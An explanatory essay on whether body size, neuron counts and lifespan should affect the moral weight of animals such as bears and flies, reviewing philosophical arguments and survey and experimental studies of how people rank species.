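# Body size, numbers and the moral weight of animals: why people value a bear above a fly, and whether they should

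## The bear, the fly and the different ways of counting them

Most people think killing a bear is worse than killing a fly. Psychologists have studied this ranking, and philosophers have debated whether it is right. The question matters in practice because people farm, fish, poison and protect animals ranging in size from cattle to insects, and the small ones are far more numerous.

People value the bear above the fly partly because the fly is so small that killing it seems to be killing less. Brian Tomasik, who writes about animal suffering on the site Reducing Suffering, observes that laypeople have strong intuitions that an ant's suffering matters less than an elephant's, even supposing that ants can suffer. In *Does size of organism matter morally*, the philosopher Alexander Pruss (2016) asked whether people would still kill insects for minor reasons if insects were as big as humans.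 He guessed that they would hesitate more, and at first he attributed this to irrational bias. Then he tried out a defence of it. A larger organism has more cells, which makes it a more complex system, much as a castle of ten thousand Lego bricks is more complex than one of a thousand. But a Great Dane is roughly ten times as heavy as a Chihuahua and presumably has ten times the cells, and he doubted that this was a reason to save the Great Dane first if both were drowning. In the comments under the post, he wrote that he was coming to think size matters little, if at all.

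The two dogs make a useful test because they differ in body and not much else. A bear and a fly differ in nearly everything, so the thought that killing the fly is "killing less" runs together three separate claims:

- The fly's body is smaller, in kilograms and in cells.
- The fly has less of a mind. It feels and understands less than the bear, or perhaps feels nothing.
- The fly loses less by dying, since it had at most some weeks ahead of it and the bear may have had years.

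Any of these can hold without the others. A bear in the last week of its life can still weigh as much as it ever did, but it has little life left to lose. A bigger body also doesn't guarantee more neurons in the cerebral cortex, which people associate with intelligence. Jardim-Messeder, Lambert and colleagues (2017), in *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain*, counted about twice as many cortical neurons in dogs as in a brown bear nearly eighteen times their weight.

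### The basic terms

An animal has moral standing if it matters morally for its own sake, to any degree. If it would be wrong to torment a bear even when no human would ever know or care, the bear has moral standing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* calls this "moral status". The same encyclopedia's *The Moral Status of Animals* compares having moral standing to showing up on a radar screen, and treats the strength of the signal as a separate question.

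Moral weight is how much a harm or benefit to one individual counts compared with the same harm or benefit to another. If sparing one bear a burn is worth as much as sparing fifty flies a burn each, a fly's burn has a fiftieth of the moral weight of a bear's.

*Comparisons of Capacity for Welfare and Moral Status Across Species* distinguishes two reasons why the fly's burn might matter less than the bear's. The burn might hurt the fly less. Or it might hurt both animals equally, with the fly's pain counting for less because it is a fly's. Peter Singer's principle of equal consideration of interests rules out the second reason but not the first. A stronger reason to rescue the bear therefore does not prove that bears have a higher moral status, because the bear may have more to gain from the rescue.

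Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. A bear is sentient because it can enjoy honey and feel pain from a broken tooth. It is uncertain whether a fly is sentient, so some philosophers argue that people should be cautious in how they treat insects.

An animal's welfare range is the difference between the best and worst its life can go for it, measured at a single moment unless a lifetime is specified. Rethink Priorities, a research group that compares ways of helping humans and animals, gives an example in *Welfare Range Estimates*. If human welfare runs from −50 to 50 and a chicken's from −5 to 5, the chicken's range is a tenth of the human's. The group multiplies welfare range by lifespan to get what it calls capacity for welfare. It also assumes that equal amounts of welfare count equally whoever has them, so it treats a species' moral weight as its capacity for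 welfare. *The Moral Importance of Low-Welfare Species* (2025) instead defines the range over a whole lifetime, which gives a short-lived animal a smaller range even if its pains are as intense as anyone's.

Aggregation means adding harms or benefits across individuals to decide what to do. In a book excerpt published by Literary Hub as *Will Humanity Ever Fully Include the Nonhuman World in Its Moral Circle*, the philosopher Jeff Sebo imagines a rescue centre that can treat either ten injured elephants or ten million injured ants. A manager who aggregates adds up the ants' losses and may find that they exceed the elephants'. A manager who refuses to aggregate, and who thinks one elephant outweighs one ant, treats the elephants however many ants there are. Under partial aggregation, a middle position, harms add up only when each is large enough compared with the harm on the other side. Each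 position has consequences that its critics find hard to accept.

### What people value and what they should value

Researchers can find out whether people value a bear above a fly by watching what people choose, but they can't determine from those choices alone whether people should, because that question is normative.

Miralles, Raymond and Lecointre (2019), in *Empathy and compassion toward other species decrease with evolutionary divergence time*, provide descriptive evidence of how people value different species. They recruited 3,500 people online and showed them pairs of photographs drawn from 52 species. Some participants had to choose which of the two individuals they would spare first if both were in danger of death. The longer ago a species last shared an ancestor with humans, the less often participants spared it, until the decline levelled off at roughly 565 million years. The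 researchers warn that the choices mix whose death would affect the participant more with which animal deserves more to survive, so a choice to spare the bear may reflect an emotional response or a moral judgement.

Some philosophers treat the common reaction as evidence of what is right. David DeGrazia, whom Tomasik quotes, reasons that if all sentient beings had equal status, people should be very anxious to find out whether insects are sentient. Most people don't find the question urgent, which DeGrazia takes as a sign that insects, if sentient, have a lower status than humans. Tomasik points out that people have a stake in discounting small brains, because life gets much harder for anyone who has to worry about mice and minnows, let alone insects. He also cites drone operators who call civilian casualties "bug splats" because people look as small as bugs from the air, which suggests that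 apparent size can reduce concern even for humans. Rethink Priorities raises a similar doubt in a report on measuring capacity for welfare: asking experts which trade-offs among animals they would endorse works only if their intuitions track the moral truth. The common ranking may still be correct, but its popularity is weak evidence for it if self-interest and visual habit would produce it anyway.

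### How many flies equal one bear

Counting by head gives each animal the same weight whatever its size, so one fruit fly equals one bear. Weighting by body mass gives each animal weight in proportion to its kilograms. For a bear of 200 kg and a fly of 1 mg:

200 kg ÷ 1 mg = 200,000,000 mg ÷ 1 mg = 200 million flies

A fruit fly weighs about one milligram. In *Transcriptional Control of Quality Differences in the Lipid-Based Cuticle Barrier in Drosophila*, females averaged 1.1 mg and males 0.76 mg.

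Weighting by neurons gives each animal weight in proportion to its number of nerve cells. Jardim-Messeder and colleagues dissolved half of a brown bear's brain into a suspension of cell nuclei, used a stain to pick out the nuclei that belonged to neurons, and doubled the count, for a total of about 9,586 million. Raji and Potter (2021), in *The number of neurons in Drosophila and mosquito brains*, applied the same technique to fruit flies, pooling three brains at a time, and arrived at an average of 199,380 per fly. So:

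9,585,600,000 ÷ 199,380 ≈ 48,000 flies

The bear was a single zoo animal that weighed 350 kg, and a lighter one might have a somewhat different neuron count. The fly's count is also in some dispute. *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila* puts it at 139,255, based on a wiring map made from electron-microscope images of one female's brain. That count raises the number of flies per bear to about 69,000. Singh and Harbison (2026), in *Sexual dimorphism in the cell number of the adult Drosophila brain*, note that published estimates run from 100,000 to 200,000 cells. The lowest estimate would give about 96,000 flies per bear. The dispute changes the result by a factor of two, while switching from neurons to body mass changes it by a factor of about four thousand.

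A larger uncertainty is which neurons to count. Nearly 97 per cent of the bear's neurons are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps coordinate movement. Tomasik quotes neuroscientists who argue that the cerebellum lacks the kind of connections that their theory ties to consciousness. Without the cerebellum, the bear has 332 million neurons, about as many as 1,700 flies have in their whole brains.

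No one knows whether welfare rises in proportion to the number of neurons. Sebo says that ten times the neurons might mean five times the welfare or twenty times. Pruss wondered whether the value of extra cells might follow a logarithmic scale, on which every tenfold increase adds the same amount. If that scale is applied to neurons, the bear scores 9.98 and the fly 5.30, so one bear equals fewer than two flies. Raji and Potter add that the number of neurons is only one measure of what an insect brain can do, alongside the number of connections, the density of the cells and the speed of signals.

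Bears and flies also differ in lifespan. *Aging mechanisms*, a review of ageing research in flies, puts the typical life of a laboratory fruit fly at about 60 days at 25 °C. Wild flies die much sooner: *Premating isolation is determined by larval rearing substrates in cactophilic Drosophila mojavensis* cites field data on several related species with a mean adult life expectancy of 2.8 days. If we assume a round figure of 25 years for a bear, it lives about 150 times as long as a laboratory fly.

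| Rule | Bear | Fruit fly | Flies equal to one bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| By head | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| By logarithm of neurons | 9.98 | 5.30 | 1.9 |
| By length of life | 25 years (assumed) | 60 days | 150 |
| By neurons, without the bear's cerebellum | 332 million | 199,380 | 1,700 |
| By neurons | 9,586 million | 199,380 | 48,000 |
| By neurons × length of life | 240 billion neuron-years | 33,000 neuron-years | 7 million |
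| By body mass | 200 kg | 1 mg | 200 million |

Suppose someone must choose between killing one bear and killing a million flies. The flies together weigh 1 kg, a two-hundredth of the bear's mass, but they have as many neurons as about 21 bears. Two people who both believe that bigger animals matter more could therefore give opposite answers unless they agree on which quantity they mean by "size".

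### Killing and causing pain

On most accounts, death is bad for an animal because of the life it takes away, so the bear's longer lifespan matters when comparing its death with the fly's. Lifespan hardly matters for a minute of pain, although more experience might fit into that minute if some brains run faster than others.

Rethink Priorities shows the gap with an invented animal that has half a human's welfare range and lives 10 years to a human's 80. Its worst pain is half as intense as the worst human pain, but its capacity for welfare over a whole life is only a sixteenth of a human's. The group has no estimates for bears or fruit flies. Its nearest species are the pig, with a median estimate of 0.515 of the human range, and the black soldier fly, at 0.013. (Both figures allow for the chance that the animal is not sentient.) If the ratio between a bear and a fruit fly is the same as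 between these two, about 40 flies in the worst pain they can feel would equal one bear in the worst pain it can feel, for the same length of time. It would take some 6,000 whole fly lives to equal one whole bear life, only because bears live longer. The group calls its estimates placeholders, and the soldier fly's runs from 0 to 0.196, so the 40 could be badly wrong.

Many people already judge killing and pain by different standards. McMahan (2015), in *The Comparative Badness for Animals of Suffering and Death*, examines the view that factory farming is wrong but that eating animals is permissible if farmers rear them humanely and kill them painlessly. Anyone who holds this view seems to think it worse to make an animal suffer a little than to deprive it of many good years. McMahan finds some support for that in most animals' weak psychological ties to their own futures, which would make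 death less bad for them without making present pain less bad. *Animals, mental time travel and the harm of death* (2026) replies that nobody can yet say with confidence which animals remember their past or imagine their future. Even if flies lose little by dying, it does not follow that hurting them is acceptable. Similarly, a survey about whose life to save reveals little about how people rank pains.

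### What each kind of study can settle

Surveys can show which animals people favour but are poor at explaining why. A bear is larger, furrier and more closely related to humans than a fly is, and any of these traits could explain the preference. Experimenters who change one trait and hold the rest fixed can identify a cause, at least in the people they test.

Researchers who vary the number of animals can measure a person's exchange rate, which is how many animals of one kind the person treats as equal to one of another kind. They can also detect scope insensitivity, which is valuing a benefit about the same however many individuals it reaches. They can't determine from either result how many flies ought to equal a bear. Researchers can also study zoo collections and donations to see what people do when money is at stake, but cost, supply and advertising affect those choices too.

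Biologists can count neurons and test for behaviour that suggests feeling, though no one knows how much feeling a given number of neurons produces. Philosophers can work out what a ranking commits a person to. For example, someone who values animals strictly by body mass has to save the Great Dane before the Chihuahua. Philosophers cannot find out by argument alone whether a fly feels anything.

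## Surveys of which animals people care about most

In the photograph survey by Miralles and colleagues, people were less likely to spare a species the more distantly it was related to humans. The researchers left out domestic animals, which people have bred partly for their looks, and replaced species famous from the media with less famous relatives, such as a beluga whale instead of a bottlenose dolphin, so that breeding and fame would not produce this result on their own. Every photograph showed an adult, because young mammals attract extra sympathy. The 52 species were humans, 46 other animals, four plants and a fungus. Participants knew only what they could see and recognise about each one.

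Each participant compared 22 pairs of organisms, answering the same one of two questions for every pair. One group chose the organism whose feelings or emotions they thought they could understand better, while the other chose whose life to spare first if both were in danger of death. The researchers analysed responses from 2,347 of the 3,509 participants, keeping only adults with a European nationality and excluding anyone who answered inconsistently when three of the pairs were repeated. A species' score, from 0 to 1, is the share of its appearances in which participants chose it.

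### Close and distant relatives

Scores for understanding ranged from 0.91 down to 0.12, and scores for sparing from 0.79 down to 0.08. Both fell as divergence time (the time since two species last shared an ancestor) increased. Divergence time is 6.7 million years for humans and chimpanzees and about 1.5 billion for humans and plants. Understanding levelled off at about 611 million years and sparing at about 565 million, with wide margins of error (518 to 703 million and 413 to 797 million). By the researchers' dates, insects split from the human line more than 611 million years ago, so they are on the flat part of both curves, along with fungi and plants.

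The researchers suggest that the curve may flatten where people stop recognising a body plan like their own, with a head at one end and matching left and right sides. Echinoderms, the group that includes starfish, descend from animals with such bodies but no longer look like them. Participants claimed to understand them no better than organisms whose ancestors never had a head. So people probably respond to visible resemblance, and kinship is only a rough stand-in for it. A coelacanth, for example, looks like a trout but is more closely related to humans than to trout.

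The two scores had a correlation of 0.87, so about three-quarters of the variation between species in one score goes along with variation in the other. Different people answered the two questions, so the match can't come from people trying to keep their answers consistent.

A few species broke the pattern. Participants spared the tick far less often than its understanding score would predict, and the oak far more often. The great white shark also scored highly for a fish so distant from humans. Disgust at parasites might explain the tick's result, though the shark also threatens people. Miralles and colleagues note that the oak and the shark are both large, and that earlier studies had found a preference for large species among vertebrates. This suggests that size may matter, but it rests on two species out of 52. The researchers also note that oaks live long, grow slowly, stand upright a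 little like a person and are highly symbolic.

Kinship can't explain every preference for a large animal over a small one. Kinship alone would rank mice above bears, because mice are slightly closer relatives of humans. *Why Humans Prefer Phylogenetically Closer Species* (Ragusa, 2025) lists rats, bats and hyenas as mammals that people tend to dislike, and octopuses as distant relatives that attract more concern than kinship would predict. It attributes the octopus's appeal to its problem-solving and play, which people read as signs of intelligence.

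### Likeness, looks, danger and food

Other researchers have asked people to rate the traits one at a time. For *Animal Images Database* (2019), Possidónio, Graça and colleagues collected 120 colour pictures of animals and asked 509 Portuguese internet users to rate 12 each on scales from 1 to 7. Participants rated how familiar, cute, dangerous and similar to humans each animal was, how edible they found its meat, and how capable it was of thinking and of feeling sensations such as pleasure and pain. To measure moral concern, the researchers also asked how acceptable it was to kill the animal for human consumption and how much the participant wanted to care for or protect it. The pictures did not show body size, since each animal stood alone on a white background in a frame of the same dimensions, and participants were not asked to rate it.

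| Group | Familiar | Similar to humans | Cute | Can feel | Wish to protect | Acceptable to kill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammals | 5.41 | 3.72 | 5.50 | 5.83 | 5.34 | 2.38 |
| Birds | 5.07 | 2.56 | 4.62 | 5.26 | 4.65 | 2.96 |
| Fish | 4.48 | 2.15 | 3.80 | 4.41 | 4.07 | 3.83 |
| Reptiles | 4.56 | 2.17 | 3.67 | 4.86 | 4.00 | 2.21 |
| Insects | 4.54 | 1.71 | 2.72 | 3.85 | 3.00 | 2.38 |
| Bivalves (such as clams) | 4.18 | 1.43 | 2.30 | 2.85 | 2.89 | 4.39 |
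| Arachnids | 3.95 | 1.76 | 2.01 | 3.89 | 2.44 | 2.52 |

The researchers sorted the animals into twelve groups, seven of which are in the table. Mammals, birds, fish, reptiles and cephalopods (octopuses and squid) were the top five for cuteness, similarity to humans, thinking, feeling and how much people wanted to protect them. Because the same groups ranked highest on all four traits, the group averages can't show which trait makes people want to protect an animal.

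Mammals and insects tie at 2.38 in the last column, but this is poor evidence that participants valued them equally. The question was about killing for human consumption, and few of these participants regarded insects as food. The wish to protect is a better guide to how people compare a bear with a fly.

Possidónio and colleagues then used regression, which estimates how much each rating predicts concern when the other ratings stay fixed. Cuteness was by far the best predictor of the wish to protect. Its coefficient was 0.60, meaning that a rise of one standard deviation in cuteness went with a rise of 0.60 standard deviations in the wish to protect. The capacity to feel had a coefficient of only 0.08. Similarity to humans, danger and the capacity to think had no detectable effect of their own. Edibility was by far the best predictor of acceptability to kill, with a coefficient of 0.81.

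These coefficients may be weaker evidence about animals than they seem, because the regressions have one case for each of the 509 participants rather than one for each animal. Someone who is fond of animals in general will tend to find them cute and want to protect them, and that alone would produce a strong link between the two.

Henseler Kozachenko and Piazza (2021), in *How Children and Adults Value Different Animal Lives*, avoided this problem by treating each animal as a case. They studied 241 children aged six to ten at four primary schools in Lancashire and 152 adults, most of them British. Participants used five-point picture scales to answer questions such as how much an animal was like them, how ugly it was, how dangerous it was and how good it would taste. For pain, they judged how much it would hurt the animal if someone hit it, kicked it or stepped on it. Then they imagined that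 19 animals, including a human, had a fatal disease and that there was only enough medicine to treat one at a time. They ranked the animals in the order they would treat them. The table shows how closely each trait matched that order, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none.

| Trait | Children 6–8 | Children 8–10 | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to humans | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.94 |
| Beauty | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
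| Intelligence | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| Capacity for pain | −0.03 | −0.34 | 0.69 |
| Taste as food | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.39 |
| Harmfulness | −0.42 | −0.04 | 0.13 |

Each correlation is based on 18 animals, so one between about −0.47 and 0.47 could easily be chance. The adults' correlation of 0.94 for similarity is far outside that range, and it means that their treatment of the animals closely followed how humanlike they found them. They mostly meant mental similarity by "like me", since their similarity ratings had a correlation of 0.83 with intelligence and 0.69 with the capacity for pain. The children's similarity ratings were more closely related to beauty, with a correlation of about 0.8.

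Henseler Kozachenko and Piazza also ranked the animals by size, from the bee to the elephant, and compared this ranking with the pain ratings. Children thought that larger animals would feel less pain, with a correlation of −0.78. Adults tended to think larger animals would feel more, but the correlation was 0.32 and could be due to chance. The children may have answered the question correctly, since a kick that would kill a bee would barely hurt an elephant. But their answers suggest that children do not start out believing that small animals feel less. The youngest children also placed worms and butterflies much higher than adults did, although all ages put mammals near the top and most invertebrates near the bottom. Bees were an exception, and most groups put them in the middle.

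The two studies asked different questions about edible animals, so their seemingly opposed findings are compatible. In Portugal, people found it more acceptable to kill the animals they considered edible. In England, the older children, and perhaps the adults, gave medicine sooner to the animals they thought tasty. Someone can think it fine to kill a chicken for dinner and still cure a sick chicken before a sick jellyfish. Henseler Kozachenko and Piazza suggest that children of eight to ten are learning where meat comes from and begin to value animals for their usefulness.

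Among the English adults, harmfulness barely predicted the order of treatment, which fits the sympathy for the great white shark. In the Portuguese data, arachnids were rated the most dangerous and got the least protection, but they were also rated among the least cute, so danger may not explain the low protection.

Neither study tested whether size has an effect beyond these traits. In *Pet Face*, Borgi and Cirulli (2016) review earlier work and name the three attributes that most consistently affect people's preferences among animals: large size, humanlike features, and babyish features such as a round face and big eyes. Babies are small, so people who favour large animals can't be following a simple rule that bigger is better.

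### Familiarity

People might also favour mammals because they know them better. Ragusa argues that people find mammals easy to read because mammals' faces, voices and movements resemble those of humans. People then get more practice from pets, children's stories and wildlife films. He reports that children who grow up with reptiles or around insects often have a weaker preference for mammals, which would be hard to explain if the preference were fixed at birth.

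Familiarity, in the sense of how often people meet an animal, matters much less. The Portuguese participants found insects about as familiar as fish and reptiles, but they wanted to protect insects a full point less on the seven-point scale. Flies and mosquitoes, which everyone knows, were among the animals they least wanted to protect. With the other ratings held fixed, participants found it very slightly more acceptable to kill more familiar animals, perhaps because many familiar animals are farm animals.

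A closer relationship may matter more than frequent contact. Across all the animals they rated, participants with a pet at home averaged 4.29 on wish to protect, compared with 3.86 for those without one. Living with a pet could make people kinder to other species, or people who like animals could be more likely to get pets. Henseler Kozachenko and Piazza did not ask about familiarity, and they list it among the traits that later studies should include.

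### Perceived minds

Most philosophers who discuss the bear and the fly would rather people responded to the animals' minds than to their looks, and there is good evidence that people do so, at least in part. *The relation between attributions of mental capacities and moral standing* (2026) surveyed 1,255 adults in Brazil, Nigeria, Italy, Saudi Arabia, India and the Philippines. It compared perceived sentience with perceived agency, the capacity to find one's way in the world and in social relationships. In all six countries, perceived sentience was more strongly linked to moral standing than any other mental capacity. This usefully extends earlier evidence, which was mixed and came overwhelmingly from Western participants. But the link is a correlation between two opinions, and people may credit an animal with more feeling because they already care about it, or with less because they want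 to eat it.

Comparing vegetarians with meat-eaters partly addresses that worry, since vegetarians have less reason to play down the minds of farm animals. In *Diet Predicts Mind and Moral Concern*, Hankins, Jenkins and colleagues (2024) first asked 41 students in York to rate animals on two scales, one for agency and one for experiences such as fear and joy, and added the two into a score out of 200. Vegetarians and vegans gave higher scores than omnivores, by about 14 to 20 points depending on the set of animals. Both groups ranked the animals in much the same way, so an appetite for meat is not the only reason a fly seems mindless. Tuna, dogfish, spiders and flies averaged 53, while chimpanzees, dogs, cows, pigs and horses averaged 140. Even the vegetarians rated food animals as having less mind than similar animals that people in Britain don't eat.

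Frogs also scored about 25 points lower than chickens, averaged across eggs, young and adults. Hankins and colleagues suggest body size as one possible reason, along with kinship and disgust. Within each species, scores rose with age, from an average of 9 for eggs and frogspawn to 51 for chicks and tadpoles and 78 for adults. Kinship stays the same as an animal grows, but size and brain development both change, so the rise may not be due to size alone.

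In a second study, 73 omnivores and 73 vegetarians or vegans in the UK rated the moral standing of five popular animals (dog, rabbit, robin, ladybird and butterfly) and five unpopular ones (skunk, rat, snake, wasp and spider) on a scale from 4 to 28. With perceived mind held fixed, the omnivores rated the popular animals 4.5 points higher than the unpopular ones. The gap was only 1.7 points among the vegetarians and vegans, who also disliked the unpopular animals less. The two sets of animals are roughly matched for size (the ladybird and the wasp, for example), so size is unlikely to explain either gap. How much people like an animal seems to affect the moral standing they give it in a way that neither size nor perceived mind explains.

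People's judgments also depend on the kind of harm. *Avoiding Animal Suffering and Preserving Human Lives* (Myers, Preston and Sanborn, 2025) reports three studies with 472 participants, who thought it worse to torture an animal than to kill it, while for humans the difference shrank or reversed. Perceived mind explained part of this, but people gave human lives more weight than it could explain. This preference for humans played a smaller role when the harm was suffering. The photograph survey and the medicine task asked only about death, so they may overstate how differently people would weigh the same animals' pain.

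### Lobsters and ants

In a UK survey, more than 80 per cent of people believed that lobsters can feel pain, but only around 56 per cent believed that ants can. Vinding, in *Reasons to include insects in animal advocacy*, points out that ants have more than twice as many neurons as lobsters, and he sees no clear reason to think that ants are less able to feel pain. He takes the difference in the survey answers as a likely sign of what he calls a smallness bias.

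Rethink Priorities surveyed 1,963 people in June 2021 and sent the results to Parliament as evidence on a bill about animal sentience. After the group adjusted the sample to match the UK population, 83 per cent agreed that lobsters can feel pain and 51 per cent agreed that ants can. Without the adjustment, the figure for ants was 56 per cent, the same as in an earlier survey that the group ran in the United States. The gap between lobsters and ants was large either way, at 32 points with the adjustment and 26 without. Only 16 per cent disagreed that ants can feel pain, and about a third were neutral or did not know.

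| Animal | Can feel pain | Is sentient | If it can feel pain, we should take that into consideration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 99% | 96% | 96% |
| Cows | 98% | 94% | 95% |
| Chickens | 98% | 89% | 94% |
| Lobsters | 83% | 59% | 78% |
| Fish | 77% | 58% | 80% |
| Honey bees | 73% | 58% | 81% |
| Shrimp | 62% | 46% | 67% |
| Flies | 54% | 36% | 42% |
| Ants | 51% | 42% | 49% |

The smallness bias looks less simple when the other animals are included. A honey bee is much smaller than most shrimp that people eat, but more people believed that bees feel pain. Cows weigh hundreds of times as much as chickens, but people gave the same answer for both, though nearly everyone agreed that they feel pain, which left little room for a difference. Wording also affected the results: when people were asked whether the animals are "sentient", agreement about lobsters fell by 24 points and the gap between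 lobsters and ants shrank to 17.

The last column, the most relevant to flies, shows whether respondents agreed that people should take an animal's pain into consideration if it can feel pain. The "if" should set aside any doubt about whether it can. For flies, 42 per cent agreed and 35 per cent disagreed, while for honey bees 81 per cent agreed. Some respondents may have ignored the "if" and answered that flies feel nothing. But if the answers are taken at face value, many people would disregard a fly's pain even if it were real, and fewer would disregard a bee's. Bees make honey and pollinate crops, while flies are pests, and this probably matters more than their difference in size.

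The RSPCA's *Animal Kindness Index 2022*, a survey for the British animal welfare charity, found that about half of the public thought lobsters, carp and bees were sentient, though these animals differ enormously in size. Three in four thought that chickens and rats have feelings. In the *Animal Kindness Index 2026*, 54 per cent thought lobsters were sentient, up nine points in a year, compared with 49 per cent for salmon. Lobsters themselves did not change in that year, so opinions like these must depend partly on what people have recently heard.

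### Why these surveys cannot isolate size

Large animals also tend to be more familiar, humanlike and big-brained, so people who ignored size and cared only about likeness to humans would still favour large animals most of the time.

A rough calculation shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose that body size has a correlation of 0.7 with perceived similarity to humans, which is an invented but plausible figure. Similarity has a correlation of 0.94 with the order in which English adults would treat sick animals. If size has no influence of its own and merely goes along with similarity, it will still show a correlation with that order of about:

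0.7 × 0.94 ≈ 0.66

A researcher who measured only size would find a strong relationship and might wrongly conclude that people value kilograms.

The usual remedy is to hold similarity fixed statistically and see whether size still predicts anything. With 18 animals, too little variation remains for a reliable answer. More animals would help, but the method could still understate the effect of size. Humans are large animals, so being large is one way of resembling them. If size makes a bear seem more like a person, holding similarity fixed removes part of the effect the researcher is looking for.

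Comparisons are more informative when the larger animal does not also have more of the other traits. A large tuna is heavier than a dog, but the students in York credited tuna with less mind. People more readily believe that a honey bee feels pain than that a shrimp does. Both cases suggest that other traits easily outweigh size. The oak and the shark suggest that size may count for something when other traits are weak. But each of these pairs differs in several ways, and someone looking for a pair to support either view could find one.

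The rankings also don't show how much more people value one animal than another. Someone who would always spare a bear before a fly might think the bear is worth two flies or two million, and researchers can only find out which by asking for an exchange rate. No real animals differ only in size, so one experiment used imaginary aliens.

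## Experiments that change one trait at a time

In *Behavioural Markers of Consciousness Shape Moral Status Judgments*, Mazor, Risoli and colleagues asked people to imagine a distant planet where scientists had discovered several species of alien. All the aliens had two eyes and hand-like limbs and ate space berries. The species were sorted into eight pairs, and the two species in each pair were identical except for two facts. In the pair that differed in size, one species was about 120 cm tall and weighed about 45 kg, while the other was about 1 cm tall and weighed about 1 g.

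After reading about a pair, participants described the difference in their own words. Then they learned that a fire had trapped a group of each species and that the scientists could save only one group, and they chose which to save. Finally, they rated how conscious each species was on sliders from 1 to 100. The researchers deliberately left "conscious" undefined, so the ratings reflect whatever people ordinarily mean by it.

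### How the number of aliens moved

The fire always trapped ten large aliens, but the number of small ones depended on earlier participants' choices. The first person in a chain chose between ten large aliens and ten small ones. Whenever someone saved the large aliens, the next person saw one more small alien, and whenever someone saved the small ones, the next person saw one fewer. Given enough people, the number of small aliens settles around the point where people are equally likely to save either group, which gives the exchange rate between the two. The other seven pairs worked the same way, with the number fixed at ten for the species that had more of the trait being tested.

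Suppose that everyone in a chain cares only about how many lives they save. The first person chooses between ten large aliens and ten small ones, and picks arbitrarily. If she saves the large aliens, the second person sees eleven small ones and saves those, which brings the number of small aliens back to ten. The chain ends at ten after ten people. If everyone instead thinks that a large alien is worth at least two small ones, all ten people save the large aliens and the chain ends at 20, the highest number it can reach.

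Experiment 1 had 50 English-speaking adults in five chains of ten. The table shows the average number at the end of the five chains, and how much more consciousness participants attributed to the species with the trait.

| Trait | Number equal to ten with the trait | Difference in perceived consciousness |
|---|---|---|
| Finer visual perception | 14.4 | 10.1 |
| Planning for the future | 13.6 | 10.9 |
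| Combining the senses | 13.6 | 8.9 |
| Humanlike DNA and blood | 13.6 | 9.9 |
| Finer emotional responses | 12.0 | Unclear |
| Self-awareness | 11.6 | 17.2 |
| Large size | 10 in four of five chains | Unclear |
| Humanlike eyes and limbs | 10 in four of five chains | None detected |

Four of the five chains for size ended at exactly ten, so the researchers detected no effect of size on whom people save. If people had weighted the aliens by body mass, ten large ones would have equalled 450,000 small ones. Finer visual perception counted for more than this 45,000-fold difference in weight, although it meant only that a species could tell apart similar shades of red and could connect a flash of light with a treat that came a second later.

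Mazor and colleagues checked whether chance could explain the other results by simulating participants who save the larger group 80 per cent of the time and otherwise choose at random. The average was above 11 or below 9 in only 368 of 10,000 simulations, and it never passed 12. The results for size and for humanlike eyes and limbs were compatible with this behaviour, but those for the other six traits were not.

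### How much the size result shows

The result is good evidence that most participants did not strongly favour large aliens. Although the chains were short, ten people are enough to push a chain to 20 if they all agree. But the researchers say the chains had probably not settled, so the final numbers are not reliable exchange rates.

The experiment could easily have missed a weak preference. Someone who thinks a large alien is worth 1.05 small ones would save ten large aliens over ten small ones, but eleven small ones over ten large ones. A chain of such people would end at ten, and so would a chain of people who ignore size.

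It could also have missed a strong preference held by a minority. Suppose three in ten people always save the large aliens, whatever the numbers, while the rest save the larger group and toss a coin when the groups are equal. About 69 per cent of chains would still end at ten, and the most likely result for five chains would be four ending at ten, which is what happened. If half of people always saved the large aliens, only about a third of chains would end at ten.

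Minorities like this do exist for other traits. In a supplementary experiment by the same researchers, 502 people chose between saving ten aliens with red blood, ten with yellow blood or eleven with green blood. Most of them, 445, saved the eleven. Of the 57 who saved a smaller group, 52 chose the aliens with red blood. About one person in ten was willing to let an extra alien die to save those with humanlike blood, but a chain would barely show this preference.

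Longer chains would have given a better test, but the researchers dropped size from Experiments 2 and 3 (212 and 390 participants). They kept eyes and limbs, which had seemed to matter as little as size in Experiment 1. Participants in Experiment 2 treated about eleven aliens with one eye above the other as equal to ten with their eyes side by side. Experiment 3 confirmed that this small preference was unlikely to be due to chance, though the number of limbs still made no detectable difference. Experiment 1 could have missed an equally small preference for size.

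Participants also never saw the aliens. They read the aliens' weights and heights beside drawings of a paperclip and a punching bag, with a bar chart comparing the heights. Figures and charts may not produce the reaction people, such as Tomasik's drone operators, have when they look at something that appears tiny.

Participants also knew that the small aliens were almost identical to the large ones in every other way. In ordinary life, people might discount small animals because a tiny body may suggest a simple mind. The consciousness ratings don't settle whether they do. The effect of size on those ratings was statistically significant by the usual test, but not by the stricter one the researchers used to reduce the risk of a fluke across eight comparisons. So the experiment suggests that few people treat size as important in itself, but it can't show whether they treat it as a clue to something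 else.

### Intelligence and feeling

If people use size as a clue to an animal's mind, telling them about the mind directly should change how they value the animal. Piazza and Loughnan (2016), in *When meat gets personal, animals' minds matter less*, told 59 American adults about an alien species called trablans. Some participants read that trablans were inquisitive, used tools and could memorise patterns. The others read that trablans could not use basic tools and often failed to learn simple rules. A scientist on the planet then suggested hunting and eating them. Of the participants who read about clever trablans, 93.5 per cent voted against hunting them, compared with 60.7 per cent of the others. Average moral standing, on a scale from 1 to 7, was 5.17 for clever trablans and 3.73 for the less clever ones.

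The researchers suspected that intelligence would matter less for an animal that participants eat. In their second study, 143 British adults who ate pork read that pigs, tapirs or trablans were either more or less clever than dogs, and that people farm the animal for meat and treat it cruelly. Participants then rated how bad and guilty they felt and how wrong it was to eat the animal. These ratings gave a score for moral standing from 0 to 100. In the third study, 117 British adults read only about pigs. Some answered for themselves, while others predicted the answers of "John", an imaginary man who owns a dog and loves bacon.

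| Study | Animal and point of view | Less intelligent | More intelligent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | Trablans, own view | 54.4 | 77.2 | 22.8 |
| Second | Tapirs, own view | 62.2 | 78.3 | 16.1 |
| Second | Pigs, own view | 43.7 | 52.7 | 9.0 |
| Third | Pigs, own view | 33.5 | 42.9 | 9.5 |
| Third | Pigs, John's view | 29.3 | 59.6 | 30.3 |

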